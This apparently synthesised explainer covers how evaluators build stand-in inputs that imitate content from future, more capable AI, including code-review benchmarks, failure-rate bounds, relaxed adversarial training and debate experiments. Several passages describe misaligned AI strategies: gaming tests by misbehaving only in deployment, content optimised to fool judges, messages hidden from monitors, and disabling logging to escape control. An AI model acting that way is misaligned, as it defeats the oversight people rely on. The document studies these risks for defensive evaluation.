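# Test inputs that stand in for content written by future, more capable AI

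## What stand-in inputs are and why evaluators need them

A stand-in input is test material used in place of content that a future, more capable AI system would produce. Evaluators need stand-ins because AI systems increasingly read what other AI systems write, and those systems keep improving. A test run today can contain only text, code or arguments that people and current models are able to write.

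Code review shows the difficulty. Programmers who want to change shared software submit a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes, which a reviewer checks for mistakes before it goes in. Many teams now give part of that job to an AI model. To measure how well such models do it, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, collected 184 past pull requests from 67 software projects and the comments human reviewers had left on them. They turned each comment into a small test program that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. The AI reviewer writes its own comments, and a coding model revises the code in response. The test program then runs again, and a pass means the AI reviewer found the same problem as the human.

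One of the comments concerns a function that checks the layout of a chat keyboard. The function crashes on certain malformed inputs because it looks inside the first row before checking that it is a row. Suppose a company picks a reviewing model for its benchmark score and keeps it for a year, by which time a much stronger AI is writing the pull requests. That AI will seldom leave this kind of bug, and its remaining mistakes may be ones that no human reviewer would have thought to look for. The benchmark counts only problems that a human reviewer raised, so the score may not hold for the new pull requests, even though it is still accurate for the old ones. Evaluators use stand-in inputs to try to find out whether it will hold before the stronger AI exists.

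### Generators, targets and distribution shift

The *generator* is the person or model that writes the content. The *target* is the system being tested, which reads that content. It can be the reviewing model in the example above, a monitor that checks another system's output for signs of harm, or a detector that distinguishes AI-written material from human-written material. The *capability gap* is the difference in measured ability between the generator and the target.

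A *judge* is a model or person that scores or compares outputs, for instance by picking the better of two essays. A *reward model* is a model that developers train to score outputs and then use to train another model. Mistakes in a reward model are especially harmful because the other model learns from them.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs that developers trained or tested a system on and the inputs it later meets. Here the cause is a change of writer. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) frames the problem for judges as a distribution shift, because the population of models whose outputs they grade keeps changing. Detectors of AI-written code face the same problem. According to *AICD Bench* (2026), a collection of tests for these detectors, most evaluations use material similar to the detector's training data and so give optimistic results, while a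 detector in real use has to handle code from models that were not in its training data.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that, for open-ended conversation with language models, specifying a probability distribution over all possible inputs does not ensure that future inputs will follow it. A claim about future performance therefore needs further assumptions that connect the test data to later use. The paper allows that a bounded workflow may justify such assumptions. A model that only reads one standard form may be such a case, but a model that reads whatever code next year's systems produce is not.

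A shift can also come from the target's own turns in a conversation. Evaluators often write the *prefix*, the part of the conversation before the response being tested, themselves or borrow it from another model. Borrowed text calls for caution because, according to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), an audit of responses that differ in distribution from the model's own does not measure the model's risk in deployment.

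Distribution shift is separate from the better-known worry that models can recognize tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A target that couldn't make this distinction would still face distribution shift, because the inputs themselves change. However, a stand-in that looks artificial may also reveal to the target that it is being tested.

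### AI systems already review each other's work

It is no longer unusual for AI to review code that AI wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records up to April 2026 from GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code. They found 248,641 pull requests with an AI author's signature and a review by an AI product, or 8.8% of the AI-written pull requests they could identify. The count rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. The search covered only reviews by AI products, so people may have reviewed many of these pull requests as well.

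AI reviews are also gaining formal weight. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number a project requires. People still do most of the reviewing. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 firms, in which 80% of firms used some AI review by March 2026 but AI agents wrote only 23% of review comments. The same study found that the average wait between submitting a change and merging it grew by 49% after firms adopted coding agents, which gives them a reason to hand more of the reviewing to AI.

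Retesting when more capable AI writers arrive works well if early mistakes do little harm and someone notices them. It works badly for a reward model, whose errors will by then have shaped another model, and for a monitor that has to catch the first serious attempt to get past it. Reviewers will improve too, but they may not keep pace with the writers. A company can replace its coding model and leave the reviewer as it was, and developers often choose a monitor smaller and cheaper than the model it watches. The capability gap between writer and reviewer can therefore widen even while every new model improves on the last.

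### Better, different in kind, or aimed at the reader

Content written by a future, more capable AI may be better than today's, may be different in kind, and may be aimed at the reader. A test that imitates one of these differences can miss the other two.

Content is *better* when it has fewer errors or stronger arguments. Better content can make a reviewer much less useful, even if the reviewer itself doesn't change. Suppose a model flags 80% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 30 changes in every 100 are faulty, it raises 24 correct alarms and 7 false ones, so about three alarms in four are right. If a stronger author reduces the faulty changes to 2 in 100, the same model raises on average 1.6 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones. Only about one alarm in seven is then right, and people will soon stop reading them. The remaining faults are probably also harder to see,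 which would lower the 80%.

Evaluators can imitate the better code a future AI might write by asking a senior engineer to write a change and giving colleagues a week to remove its faults. The result will be clean, but it will follow conventions the target has seen many times, and nobody will have chosen it for its ability to get past the target's review.

Content is *different in kind* when it uses forms or ideas that nobody now produces. A future program might correctly replace a page of ordinary conditions with a single table of numbers, in a style that no textbook describes. A future proof might rest on a concept that has no name yet. Evaluators could imitate the program by using a tool to convert ordinary code into tables of numbers. The target would then read unfamiliar code, but the conversion would keep every mistake in the original and add no new ideas. Nor would anyone have selected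 the result for its effect on the reader. The code would also be strange only in a way that the evaluators thought of, and this limit is hard to avoid.

Content is *aimed at the reader* when some process has selected it because it changes the reader's behavior. Suppose evaluators generate 1,000 versions of one faulty change and keep the version that the reviewing model approves most confidently. That version might contain a remark that the security team has already checked the function. The code is as faulty as before and its form is ordinary, so this stand-in misses the other two differences, but it does exploit a real weakness. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) observes that plausible rationales can mislead judges even when an agent's actions are unsafe, and that the problem is worse when agents learn to optimize for the judge's score.

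Nothing in that process requires an AI that wants to deceive anyone. Selection by approval is enough.

Both "better" and "aimed" content can change a reader's mind. The difference is whether the content was selected for being correct or for winning the reader's approval. Selecting for either gives the same result as long as the reader approves only what is correct, but the results differ where the reader makes mistakes. Evaluators can look for these mistakes by holding quality fixed, keeping the same faulty code and varying only the explanation around it. If approvals rise, the explanation is responsible.

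Real content from a stronger AI could well be all three at once, and passing a separate test for each does not guarantee passing a test that combines them. For example, a reviewer might cope with clean code and ignore a reassuring remark in sloppy code, but still accept the same remark when everything around it is excellent.

### Selecting and training against a score

Evaluators commonly use one of two methods to make an ordinary generator score unusually well. The simpler is *best-of-n sampling*, in which they draw n outputs, have a judge score each, and keep the highest-scoring one. The generator stays the same, but rare outputs that the judge scores highly become common among the winners. If a feature appears in a proportion p of outputs, the chance that at least one of n independent outputs has it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a feature found in one output in a thousand, that chance is 0.1% with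 a single output, about 10% with 100 and about 63% with 1,000. If the judge wrongly scores outputs with that feature above all others, these are also the chances that the final output contains it.

*Reinforcement learning* changes the model that generates the outputs. A reward model or some other check scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Over many rounds, the model can come to produce outputs that the original would almost never have written, even in as many drafts as anyone could practically sample. Training can also magnify small errors in the scoring. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that when an AI uses computing power to devise its plans, that power can amplify a small ambiguity in people's instructions.

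What either method produces depends on how its outputs are scored. Selection gives better content when the score comes from a reliable check, such as a thorough set of software tests, and content aimed at the target when the score is the target's own verdict. Many real scores mix the two, so an evaluator who reports only that the outputs came from best-of-n sampling has not said which difference the test imitates.

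### The families of stand-in

The table sets out the main families. The last column matters most when someone wants to carry a result over to a future system.

| Family and how evaluators make it | Who writes the content | Difference it imitates | What it obviously lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert-written content.** A specialist plays the part of the stronger AI, usually for a less expert reader. | Human experts | Better; also aimed, if the expert's task is to win the reader over | Forms and ideas foreign to people; machine speed and volume |
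| **Strengthened model output.** A current model gets extra time, extra drafts or information that the target does not have. | A current model with help | Better | Abilities far beyond the current model's; an unfamiliar style |
| **Output made strange.** Evaluators ask for unusual notation or structure, or rewrite ordinary text mechanically. | A current model or a conversion program | Different in kind, mostly on the surface | New ideas; any strangeness the evaluators did not think of |
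| **Graded series.** Generators ordered from weak to strong do the same tasks, and evaluators measure how the target's behavior changes along the way. | Several existing models | Better, as a direction of change | Any content from beyond the strongest model; a guarantee that the trend continues |
| **Judge-optimized output.** Best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning pushes up the score that a judge gives. | A current model under selection or training | Aimed at the reader | Greater general ability; tricks that the search did not reach |
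| **Planted messages.** Evaluators hide a message in ordinary-looking text, so that they know it is there, and see whether a monitor finds it. | Evaluators, or a current model on their instructions | Aimed, at getting past the monitor; sometimes different in kind | Codes that a future AI would devise for itself |

Some of the families are easy to combine. For example, an expert can write twenty arguments and a judge can pick the most convincing one, or evaluators can plant a message in the output of every model in a graded series. Combining families improves *coverage*, the share of future inputs that resemble something in the test set closely enough for the test to be informative. Nobody can calculate this share yet, because the AI that will write those inputs does not exist.

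Evaluators can, however, check how well a stand-in would have worked in the past. In a *backtest*, they take a stand-in built from older material, use it to predict a target's behavior, and compare the prediction with how the target behaves on the output of later models, which is now available.

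## Theoretical arguments about what a stand-in can show

Until later models exist, evaluators cannot run a backtest and can only reason from the results they have to content that nobody has written yet. Probability theory shows which assumptions this reasoning needs, and some conclusions need far more assumptions than others.

### From test results to a future failure rate

Let P be the distribution of the stand-in inputs and Q the distribution of the inputs that the target will meet in the future. For each input x, F(x) = 1 if the target misbehaves on x, and F(x) = 0 if it does not. Testing gives an estimate of the failure rate under P. Evaluators want r_Q, the failure rate under Q, and in principle they can get it by reweighting the test results:

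r_Q = E_P[(Q(x)/P(x)) · F(x)]

Here E_P means an average over inputs drawn from P, and Q(x)/P(x) is the weight of input x. If changes to login code make up 2% of the test and 10% of future pull requests, each failure on login code has a weight of 5. A failure on a kind of change that nobody will submit has a weight of 0.

The formula holds only if P covers Q, meaning that every input with some probability under Q also has some probability under P. An input that P leaves out never comes up in testing, so there is no result to reweight. If u is the share of future inputs that P does not cover, the future failure rate splits into two parts:

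r_Q = (1 − u) · r_covered + u · r_uncovered

Test results are evidence only about r_covered, the failure rate on the future inputs that P covers. Without further assumptions, r_uncovered, the failure rate on the rest, could be anything from 0 to 1. The upper bound on r_Q is therefore the upper bound on the covered inputs' contribution plus u, the share of future inputs that P does not cover.

Even a small u can dominate the bound on r_Q. If a target passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate r under P is about 0.3%, because the chance of a clean run, (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, is about 5% at that rate. If 5% of future inputs are uncovered and the other 95% follow the same distribution as the test, the bound on r_Q becomes 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. Running 10,000 clean tests instead of 1,000 would lower it only to about 5.0%, while raising coverage from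 95% to 99% would lower it to about 1.3% without any extra tests.

Thin coverage can be almost as bad as none. Suppose a kind of change makes up one in 1,000 test inputs but one in 20 future inputs, so its weight is 50. A set of 1,000 tests would contain about one example of it. If the target failed on half of all such changes, those failures would add 2.5 percentage points to r_Q, but there would still be a 61% chance that the tests showed none of them.

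The calculation also assumes that evaluators recognize every failure. If they notice only half of the target's failures, 1,000 tests with no observed failures support a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. This problem is likely to get worse as stand-ins imitate stronger writers, because the evaluators, as well as the target, have to understand the content.

Reweighting is practical when researchers know the input distribution. In *importance sampling*, they draw inputs on which a rare event is common, then use weights to correct for that choice. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares this method with one that extrapolates from a model's internal activations. Its simple test case is estimating how often a language model's top choice for the next token is one particular rare token. Real inputs are harder to handle because researchers often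 know their distribution only through a large number of examples. ARC lists a method for handling such distributions among the things its wider research approach needs. There are no examples of a future writer's content, so nobody can calculate the weights for it.

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017) offer a guarantee that does not require coverage. They train neural networks on worst-case changes to their data and guarantee performance for every distribution within a set distance of the original. The distance depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The guarantee can therefore include inputs that never appeared in training if they lie close to inputs that did. To apply this to a stand-in, evaluators would need to know how far future content lies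 from today's. They would also need a sensible measure of distance for text and code, where changing a single character can turn a correct program into a dangerous one.

### Four claims and what each requires

Evaluators might use a stand-in to support any of four claims, which differ greatly in what they require. They do not always need to know the future failure rate.

The claim that *a failure exists* requires the least, because one confirmed failure proves it, whatever P looks like. To conclude that the failure will matter later, evaluators need only assume that similar inputs will occur.

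Evaluators can often defend the claim that model A is safer than model B when they could not defend an estimate of either model's failure rate. If they give both models the same inputs, any bias in the stand-in that affects both equally cancels out of the comparison. Suppose A fails on 2% of test inputs and B on 6%, and the test covers 95% of future inputs. If the covered inputs follow the test distribution, they add 3.8 percentage points less to A's overall failure rate than to B's. B can then be safer overall only if A's failure rate on the uncovered inputs is more than 76 percentage points higher than B's. That could happen if, for instance, someone had optimized the future content against A in particular, but it is an extreme case.

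*The failure rate is r.* No terms cancel here, and evaluators need both the weights and the coverage. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. Evaluators can expect a similar score on more questions from the same set. To expect similar performance on real tasks, they must also assume that the questions are a good proxy for those tasks.

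No sample of inputs can establish that a model has no serious failures, even without any distribution shift. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) considers a model that has behaved acceptably N times and will run M more times on inputs from the same distribution. If every failure rate was equally likely at the outset, the chance of at least one failure in those M runs is M/(N + M + 1). After 1,000 clean tests and before 10,000 uses, that is 91%. Hubinger describes the starting assumption as conservative, and the risk falls considerably if it takes several failures to cause a disaster. Still, a company that wants to rule out even one failure needs far more test runs than deployed uses, or some other source of evidence.

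### Whether failing is strong evidence and passing weak

A common view is that failing a test is strong evidence and passing it is weak evidence. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a version of this view for tests of AI capabilities. Success at a task proves that the system has the ability, but failure may mean only that the evaluators did not find the right way to bring it out. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that bad behavior in a *honeypot*, a staged situation in which an AI could apparently do harm unnoticed, demonstrates misalignment, but good behavior there is not robust evidence of alignment.

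This asymmetry is correct for the claim that a failure exists. It becomes unreliable when evaluators want to know whether the target will fail on real future content, because a strange stand-in can cause failures that real content never would. Suppose evaluators rewrite faulty programs as tables of numbers with random names, and a reviewing model approves 30% of them. A future AI might never write programs like that, and might instead write clear code because other programs and people have to work with it. Those failures would then all have zero weight in the formula for r_Q.

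A target is sound here if it would handle the real future content well. How much a test result should change anyone's mind depends on how often sound targets fail the test and how often unsound ones do. The table below uses invented figures and assumes a 50% chance, before the test, that the target is unsound.

| Stand-in | Sound targets that fail | Unsound targets that fail | Odds of unsound after a fail | Odds of unsound after a pass |
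|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic but narrow | 2% | 30% | 15 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Strange | 40% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Harder than any real content | 60% | 99% | 1.65 to 1 | 1 to 40 |

The common view, that failing is strong evidence and passing is weak evidence, holds for a stand-in that is realistic but narrow. If the stand-in is strange, neither result means much. If it is harder than anything real, passing is strong evidence and failing is weak evidence. Evaluators would like to have such a test, but they cannot directly confirm that a test is this hard, because that depends on how targets would behave on content that does not exist yet.

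When a test converts faulty programs into a strange format, evaluators can check whether the strangeness alone explains a reviewer's failure to find the faults. One way is to convert sound programs too. If the reviewer also makes errors on those, it probably can't read the format, and its approval of the faulty programs shows little about its ability to find faults. Evaluators can also undo the conversion one step at a time. A failure that persists in ordinary code is much more worrying than one that disappears as soon as the variables have normal names.

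How much evidence a passed test provides also depends on how the target chooses its behavior. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, intends to use it 10,000 times, and initially believes there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned. A misaligned assistant prefers to write code with security holes, and the company deploys the assistant only if it passes every test.

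If a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random on 1% of inputs, a clean run lowers the company's estimate of the probability of misalignment from 50% to below one in 20,000. If the assistant recognizes every test, it behaves well until deployment, and a clean run leaves the estimate at 50%. If it cannot distinguish tests from real use but chooses the rate of misbehavior that serves it best, that rate is about one in 1,000 in the simplest version of the model. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it introduces about ten vulnerabilities on average during deployment. By Bayes' rule, a clean run then lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%.

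### Describing inputs that nobody can yet produce

In ordinary *adversarial training*, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, and training penalizes that behavior. The method fails when the adversary cannot produce the input that matters. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A model could behave well unless its input contains those primes. The model can check them with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to find them. Someone may eventually publish the primes, and the model could then encounter them in deployment. Evaluators might try to deal with inputs that the adversary cannot produce by describing them instead.

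In late 2026, Elon Musk said he had heard that an AI laboratory might have cracked RSA-2048, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (路老闆, 2026) found that no government, company or research team had announced a break by December 5. The example still stands, though it might not for much longer. If the factors appear, evaluators can add them to their tests that day, but models already in use could be given them the same day.

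Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Such a description is called a *pseudo-input*, and the approach is called *relaxed adversarial training*. Christiano required that it still be reasonably easy for the model to avoid unacceptable behavior on every pseudo-input, and that the adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model misbehaves if there is one. A description such as "whatever would make the model want to kill everyone" breaks the first condition, because no model could be safe against it. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful don't count as unacceptable, so the method aims to show that the model has no serious failures.

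Hubinger replaces the restriction on descriptions with probabilities. For each pseudo-input, the tester estimates the following product:

(chance that a future input fits the description) × (chance that the target misbehaves if it does)

The largest product is an estimate of the failure rate. It can't exceed the true rate, and it equals the true rate only if a single description fits every failure. If a tester expects 1% of future pull requests to justify a change with a mathematical theorem that nobody has proved yet, and expects the reviewer to wrongly approve 30% of them, the product is 0.3%. That is as large as the bound that evaluators get from 1,000 tests without a failure.

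The hard part is now estimating two numbers rather than producing the input, and this requires two abilities. The tester must be *calibrated* about deployment, so that things it calls 1% likely happen about 1% of the time. It must also understand the target's internal workings well enough to predict how the target would behave on an input that the tester cannot run. Hubinger's tester is a strengthened version of the target, working with people and with tools for inspecting the target. He reasons that the target must be able to recognize any condition that changes its behavior, so a strengthened version should be able to work out which conditions matter. But if the target is misaligned, the tester may be too, so he suggests using an earlier version that people still trust.

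The tester can start out uncertain and refuse to approve any model it does not understand, so it does not have to prove that a bad model is bad. Hubinger thinks the hard part is finding a good model that is transparent enough to be approved and still performs about as well as its competitors. He thinks the approach is unlikely to work without suitable transparency methods.

Evaluators can already use a more modest version. They can list the inputs they expect but cannot produce, and consider whether each has a substitute that the target cannot tell from the real thing. For the pull request that relies on an unproved theorem, evaluators can invent an impressive theorem and see whether the reviewer approves something it cannot check. False factors of RSA-2048 would not work, because the target can multiply them and see that they are wrong. Evaluators would have to imitate the effect of the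 true factors some other way, perhaps by perturbing the target's internal states.

### Crossing a large shift in small steps

Evaluators may be able to prepare for far more capable AI one generation at a time. Models ten generations from now may be very unlike today's, but the next generation may differ only a little, so evaluators could build a stand-in for that generation alone. When it arrives, they would replace the stand-in with its real output, retest, and build a new stand-in for the generation after it. The uncovered share u might be small at every step, even though it would be very large for a stand-in built today for models ten generations away.

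The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument about alignment in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He says people need each generation of AI to behave well at its own level of ability and to help make the next one safe. He thinks it is misleading to picture one AI whose good behavior has to survive a leap from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability.

The safety plans of several AI companies also depend on capability growing in small steps between tests. Barnett and Thiergart describe how evaluators space their tests so that the ranges of capability they consider safe overlap. Each test looks for *precursors*, milder abilities that should appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this order. The gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the gap between two tests, or a single cause may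 produce both at once. For example, a new training method could, in the same release, make a generator better at both writing subtle bugs and explaining them away, and a stand-in built from the previous generation would show neither improvement.

Errors may also accumulate. If each step has a 97% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that every step succeeds is 74% over ten steps and 54% over twenty. This calculation does not apply if evaluators begin each step by retesting the target on real output from the new generation and checking the results against something reliable, such as whether the code works, because an error in the last stand-in then does not carry over. Errors do carry over when each judge learns from the previous judge's verdicts. A blind spot in the original judge can then reach every later one, and comparing neighboring judges will not expose it.

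*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that training an AI to be *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down, is liable to produce a brittle proxy instead. The AI's behavior would look right in training but be slightly misdirected, and in a smarter AI it would be badly misdirected. If the divergence grows gradually and shows in behavior, retesting after each small increase in capability should catch it early. But if the proxy and real corrigibility lead to the same behavior on every available test input, passing the tests after many small increases provides little evidence about the increase at which the behavior will differ.

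### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

Carlsmith explains why the step from safe to dangerous inputs may differ in kind from all earlier steps. He calls an input *dangerous* if it gives an AI a real chance to go rogue successfully, for instance by escaping human control. Nobody can safely test whether the AI would decline that chance, because a failed test might be a catastrophe. Developers therefore have to train and test on safe inputs and rely on good behavior carrying over to dangerous ones, without being able to learn from a failure. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

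Carlsmith lists several difficulties. People may be unable to judge complicated behavior even on safe inputs, or to produce the behavior they want. The AI may be working against them, and its reasoning may be opaque. They also cannot get some of the data they would like, such as how the AI reacts when someone really has cured cancer or factored RSA-2048. This lack of data is also why stand-ins are necessary. Carlsmith adds that safe inputs become scarcer as AI grows more capable, because a more capable system finds dangerous options in more situations.

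Carlsmith is concerned with a change in what the AI can do, whereas a stand-in imitates a change in who wrote the content. A single message can involve both. Suppose a stronger AI sends a monitoring model a working plan for switching off its own logging. Evaluators can put such a plan in a test, but they have to make sure it doesn't work, and a capable monitor might notice. Carlsmith considers such *fake rogue options* useful but not dependable. Opportunities that arise from a lot of technological progress may be much harder to fake than to recognize as fake.

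His more hopeful argument concerns an AI that follows instructions on safe inputs and is not trying to mislead anyone. Developers can then study how its behavior carries over from one group of safe inputs to another. He imagines an AI that must never press a button that would help with its work, and that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins football team. Developers can leave fans of three other teams out of training, introduce them later, and check that the AI still doesn't press the button. If it passes on the first try with all three, developers have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

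The reasoning works because a new group of football fans is much like the earlier ones. Evaluators can use the same design for stand-ins by holding out several existing generators and predicting the target's behavior on each. Success would support a prediction about another generator of roughly the same ability, but it would be weaker evidence about one that can do something none of the others could. Carlsmith likewise accepts that the move to dangerous inputs may differ in important ways from every shift that developers can study safely. He recommends against making an AI more capable at the same time as first giving it dangerous options. Evaluators could similarly change the generator and the target one at a time, so that they know which change caused a new failure.

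### How a bad stand-in comes to light

A *reversed ranking*, in which reviewer A did better than reviewer B on the stand-in but does worse on real content, is an especially damaging result in a backtest against a newer generator. Ranking reviewers takes fewer assumptions than estimating their failure rates, so the stand-in has failed at one of its easier uses. Chance can also reverse a ranking when the original difference was small. Two reviewers with the same true failure rate of 2.5% will differ by ten or more failures in 1,000 independent tests about one time in six. A reversal would be much harder to attribute to chance if the original counts were 20 and 60 failures.

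Evaluators should also check whether a stand-in's error grows with each generation of AI. If the stand-in underestimates the failure rate by about one percentage point every time, they can add a point to its estimate and keep using it. If the error is one point, then two, then four, the new content is becoming less like the test inputs, and a fixed correction will not help. The reviewer must stay the same throughout this comparison, because updating it could hide a growing error or create one.

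Failures of a kind never seen in testing are direct evidence of gaps in test coverage. Evaluators can look for such gaps before any failure occurs by sorting the new generator's outputs into kinds and counting the kinds that appear only once. If 50 kinds appear exactly once among 1,000 outputs, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 5% of further outputs from the same generator will belong to kinds not yet seen. The estimate depends on how finely the evaluators divide the kinds, and it does not apply to the next generator.

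A stand-in can fail as a test even if its content has no errors, because the target may recognize that it is being tested. To check for this risk, evaluators can train a simple classifier to separate stand-ins from real inputs. If the classifier succeeds easily, the target may be able to do the same. Evaluators should then compare how the target behaves on stand-ins that it does and does not identify as tests, since recognition matters only if it changes behavior. Kovařík and colleagues leave open whether, as AI becomes more capable, the ability to build realistic tests will improve faster than the ability to detect them.

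A test can fail even if the target can only occasionally distinguish real use from testing. In one theoretical model, the target usually cannot tell which it is in, but real use sometimes contains a clue that could not appear in a test. If such clues are common enough, a misaligned target does best by behaving well until it sees one, so it passes every test, no matter how many are run. Content that only a more capable AI could have written might be such a clue.

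## Experiments in which human experts play the future AI

One way to test how a reader copes with a more capable writer is to have a person play the writer. Researchers proposed this when AI could not yet argue well enough to play the part. The experiments that followed measured how often a person could mislead a reader who knew less.

### Replacing AI debaters with people

The idea comes from work on *debate*, a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. Its supporters hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge can recognize correct answers they could not have found alone. But if judges have weaknesses a debater can exploit, training AI to win debates will produce convincing falsehoods. Language models could not yet hold such debates when Irving and Askell (2019) wrote *AI Safety Needs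 Social Scientists*, so they suggested testing human judges with human debaters, one honest and one lying.

They listed what an informative test needs. The experimenters must know the right answer, the judge must not, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters should know more than the judge, who still needs a few facts to check. The debaters should also show no "tells", signs of lying that an AI would not give off. In one of their games, two debaters argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only one pixel chosen by each debater. The honest player usually won in informal play. However, a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI might not, so the honest player might not win as often when the debaters are AIs.

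Irving and Askell also wanted experts to debate questions from their own field in front of lay judges. They warned that many experts have practice only in telling the truth. If an expert lies clumsily, the judge will seem better at spotting lies than they are.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed *sandwiching*, an experiment with real models. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries, without the experts' help, to get the model to do the task as well as the experts would. The experts then check the result. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then grade the advice. The current model stands in for the future AI, and researchers create the capability gap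 by choosing weaker supervisors instead of a stronger writer.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the design. Participants answered difficult exam questions, as well as questions about stories of about 5,000 words under a five-minute limit. They could question an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

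| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People and the assistant together did better than either alone, but still scored well below the experts. They were also overconfident. When the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions.

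Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using existing answer keys instead of experts and by telling participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for a real AI that knows more than its supervisors. They also left out two people, one of the five participants on each task, who did better alone than the assistant did. One talented person could therefore close the capability gap that the experiment depended on.

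The assistant made errors, but nobody had told it to mislead anyone. Sandwiching of this kind imitates a writer that is better than the reader in some respects, but not one that targets the reader's weaknesses. It also needs experts who outperform the model. Cotra hoped that methods which had worked for supervisors at several levels of ability would keep working once the model overtook the best experts. This is a form of the argument for crossing a large shift in small steps, and it has the same weakness, which is that nobody can check the last step.

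### Debate against a single unreliable expert

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) again had people play the AI's role, and chose people who were good at arguing for positions they did not hold. Of the 19 participants, 12 were on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with years of training in Jewish legal argument. Participants served as both debaters and judges.

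The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Readers with unlimited time answered these questions correctly, while most readers with only 45 seconds got them wrong. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. Lying debaters often took longer to write, which was one of the tells that had worried Irving and Askell, so the judge saw the two speeches only after both were finished.

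For comparison, the researchers used *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy represents a bad case of training AI on human ratings, where the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones that sound true. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so a round could contain as much argument as a round of debate.

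Judges gave a probability for each answer and decided when to stop. Their score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Giving the correct answer 90% after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, and giving it only 5% scores −4.3 or worse. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging the session until they have seen most of the story.

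Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0. Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored above −1, the score for declaring 50–50 at the start. In the other conditions, judges were right more often than chance, but confident mistakes and extra rounds brought their average score below −1.

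The 10-point difference in accuracy is only moderately strong evidence. It comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The researchers also began collecting debates in February 2023 but consultancies only in June, so the mix of participants and their experience differed between the two.

The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 played the expert, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because a bad lie is easy to detect, while judges may never lose their doubts about an honest consultant. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. About a third of the text it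 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

On this task, then, human experts were a more demanding stand-in than GPT-4. Evaluators who tested judges only against GPT-4 would have concluded that a single dishonest expert was fairly harmless.

### A prediction about more skilled debaters

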